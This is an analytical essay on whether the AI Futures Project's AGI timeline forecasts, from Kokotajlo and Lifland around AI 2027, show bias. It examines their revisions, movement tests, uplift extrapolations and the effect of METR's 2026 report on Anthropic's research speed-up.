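Kokotajlo clearly had short AGI timelines before he had a scenario to defend. His median reached 2030 in November 2020, the date he also remembers getting from Cotra's biological anchors spreadsheet, and work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began more than three years later. That order fits self-selection. Lifland's case is less clear. In 2021 he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety, because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines and biased them further. He then worked with such people on the scenario, and his median moved earlier by seven years between January 2024 and publication. He gives real evidence for much of the change, but he also admits that the people around him influenced it.

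### Accepting unwelcome news

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The passage of time can't explain shifts that large, because the forecast of someone who always expected AGI to be three years away would have shifted by only nine months.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought AI might be doing eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. Progress fell a little short of expectations: it was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. In December the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models published with the scenario, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

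The AI Futures Project drew unwelcome press coverage when it moved its forecast later. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group complained that some articles compared its old most likely year with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

The later dates are fairly good evidence against the simplest accusation, that the group says whatever makes AGI seem close. In an invented example, a critic starts with a 30% suspicion that the group is protecting its famous date. The chance that it would publish later dates after disappointing news might be 30% if the suspicion is right and 80% if it is wrong. Seeing the later dates then lowers the suspicion to about 14%. Some suspicion should remain, because a group that fears embarrassment in 2027 also has a motive to move its dates later.

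In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their group's scenario. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, but they thought that method was worse. By August they had raised the figure to 70–90%.

The exception was public attention to AI, which they called their biggest error. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader objected that they were relying on the people they happened to notice. One author agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over the authors' impressions, but still thought other measures might show a rise.

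### Running the movement test

The group mostly published medians, so nobody can run the test for drift or excessive movement on most of the record. Each author's list contains only one pair of probabilities for the same deadline. A third pair, from Redwood Research, is useful for comparison.

| Forecaster | Event | Change in probability | Squared movement | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
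| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2020 | Human-level AI by 2040 | 30% to 40% | 0.010 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Lifland, 2021 to July 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | About 10% to 20% | 0.010 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% to just under 30% | About 0.02 | 0.13 to 0.21 |

The drift is 10 points towards early AI for each of the two authors and nearly 15 for Redwood's forecaster. Uncertainty rose in all three cases, although a rational forecaster's uncertainty should fall on average. A single rise doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, since uncertainty rises whenever an unlikely event comes to look more likely. When a reader asked whether a year of data should reduce the group's uncertainty, the AI Futures Project correctly answered that it should in expectation, but that uncertainty could easily go up.

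The two authors' movement adds up to 0.02, and Augenblick and Rabin's main test requires at least 150 times as much. Both pairs also predate the scenario, so they couldn't show that its success had biased anyone. Even if Kokotajlo's probability of top-expert AI before 2028 had risen from 15% to 50% during 2026, his total would have grown by only about 0.12.

A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds by 2030 in November 2020 and again in November 2025. If he meant the same event both times, his probability for 2030 showed almost no net change over the five years. In between, his median was as early as 2027, so his probability for 2030 must have risen and then fallen, but the medians don't show by how much.

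Better data are now accumulating, because the group's website keeps dated copies of its authors' full distributions. But in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the definition so that their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then some of them had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it. A critic who compared forecasts from before and after would mistake the new definition for a change of mind.

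### How much the modellers' judgement decides

The group's models turn measurements into dates, but people choose many of the inputs. One disputed choice is how to extend the trend METR has measured in the length of tasks AI can do. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks now and full automation requires 2,000-hour tasks, about 11 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches that length in about 49 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes only 31 months, and the curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45. A few years of data can't easily distinguish the two curves.

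The critic titotal criticised the scenario's model on this and other points in 2025. In response, the modellers conceded that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical behaviour, and they dropped one of their arguments for an accelerating trend. They kept a guess about the highest possible score on one benchmark, saying it was better than fitting no curve. These corrections contributed to Lifland's two-year change to his forecast that July.

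Forecasters also have to judge how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as full automation. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter requirement takes about 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at his four-month doubling time, or less if the trend accelerates. His date for automated coding moved by about a year and a half in total, so most of the change had other causes.

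By August the group doubted that any finite task length corresponded to full automation, and preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the wait is

*D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)],

where *D* is the doubling time, *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift that counts as automated coding. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Starting in mid-August 2026, different inputs from the same post give very different dates.

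| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (from the full model) | September 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is unusually frank in acknowledging that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple model's output before he set his for uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating task lengths, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the three results weren't fully independent, since one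 person with a settled view had guessed the inputs to all of them. Three months later, METR's report included findings that the whole model had not predicted.

Other critics objected more to the scenario's narrative than to its calculations. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* agreed that AI would progress very quickly, but said the scenario read like "a backwards rationalisation" of how superintelligence might arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote it forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. Both accounts can be partly right, because Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2027 when they began. Writing the scenario could test whether that date was coherent, but it didn't provide independent evidence for the date.

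Second Thoughts objected that the 65% pace came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario's defenders replied that AI companies' revenue, a more practical measure, had since exceeded the prediction. Forecasters disagree about how informative benchmarks are, and Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize.

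### Back to 2027

The title of the November update said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". A critic could find it suspicious that the group had returned to its famous date, and that it published quickly and warned of possible errors. But its main evidence came from outside the group and contradicted the assumption about research speed that had helped lengthen its forecasts a year earlier.

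METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR also concluded that growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, but the public version omits the supporting evidence.

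The group estimates that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.8 is METR's guess at AI's share of the extra progress and 0.9 is the extra progress itself. If AI's share were 50%, the figure would be 1.45. If the share were still 80% but the overall speed-up were only 1.1, the figure would be 1.08, and there would be little reason to change a forecast. At 1.7, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario.

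Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7, and the median for superhuman AI researchers became February 2027. Few runs had come that close, and if the model's structure is wrong, those few may match by accident. The team reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed. Two other extrapolations also supported their estimate. Extending the recent rate of progress, without further acceleration, gave a date before the end of 2027, and extending engineers' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.

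### What other forecasters did

Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a forecasting group without a scenario to defend, had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. That cut the time remaining by about two thirds. Kokotajlo's move from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027 cut his remaining time by about half or more. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but Kokotajlo's change doesn't look unusually large.

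Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. METR's report prompted many of the changes, so they aren't independent confirmations. Mowshowitz put the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the updates were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

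If he is right about the delay, the AI Futures Project's forecasts in early 2026 were too late, though its critics would expect them to be too early. Todd's comparison of forecasts supports him. Moving to later dates makes the group look honest, but the move now seems to have been in the wrong direction.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed with one another until November 2026. In January, Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same evidence and the same employer, but their median forecasts were four years apart. When a reader pointed out in August that the gap wasn't closing, Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and one of the forecasters said they should discuss it more among themselves. In November, all of them expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. METR's report could have persuaded each of them separately, or they could have persuaded one another. Individual forecasts recorded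 before they discussed the report would help to show which happened.
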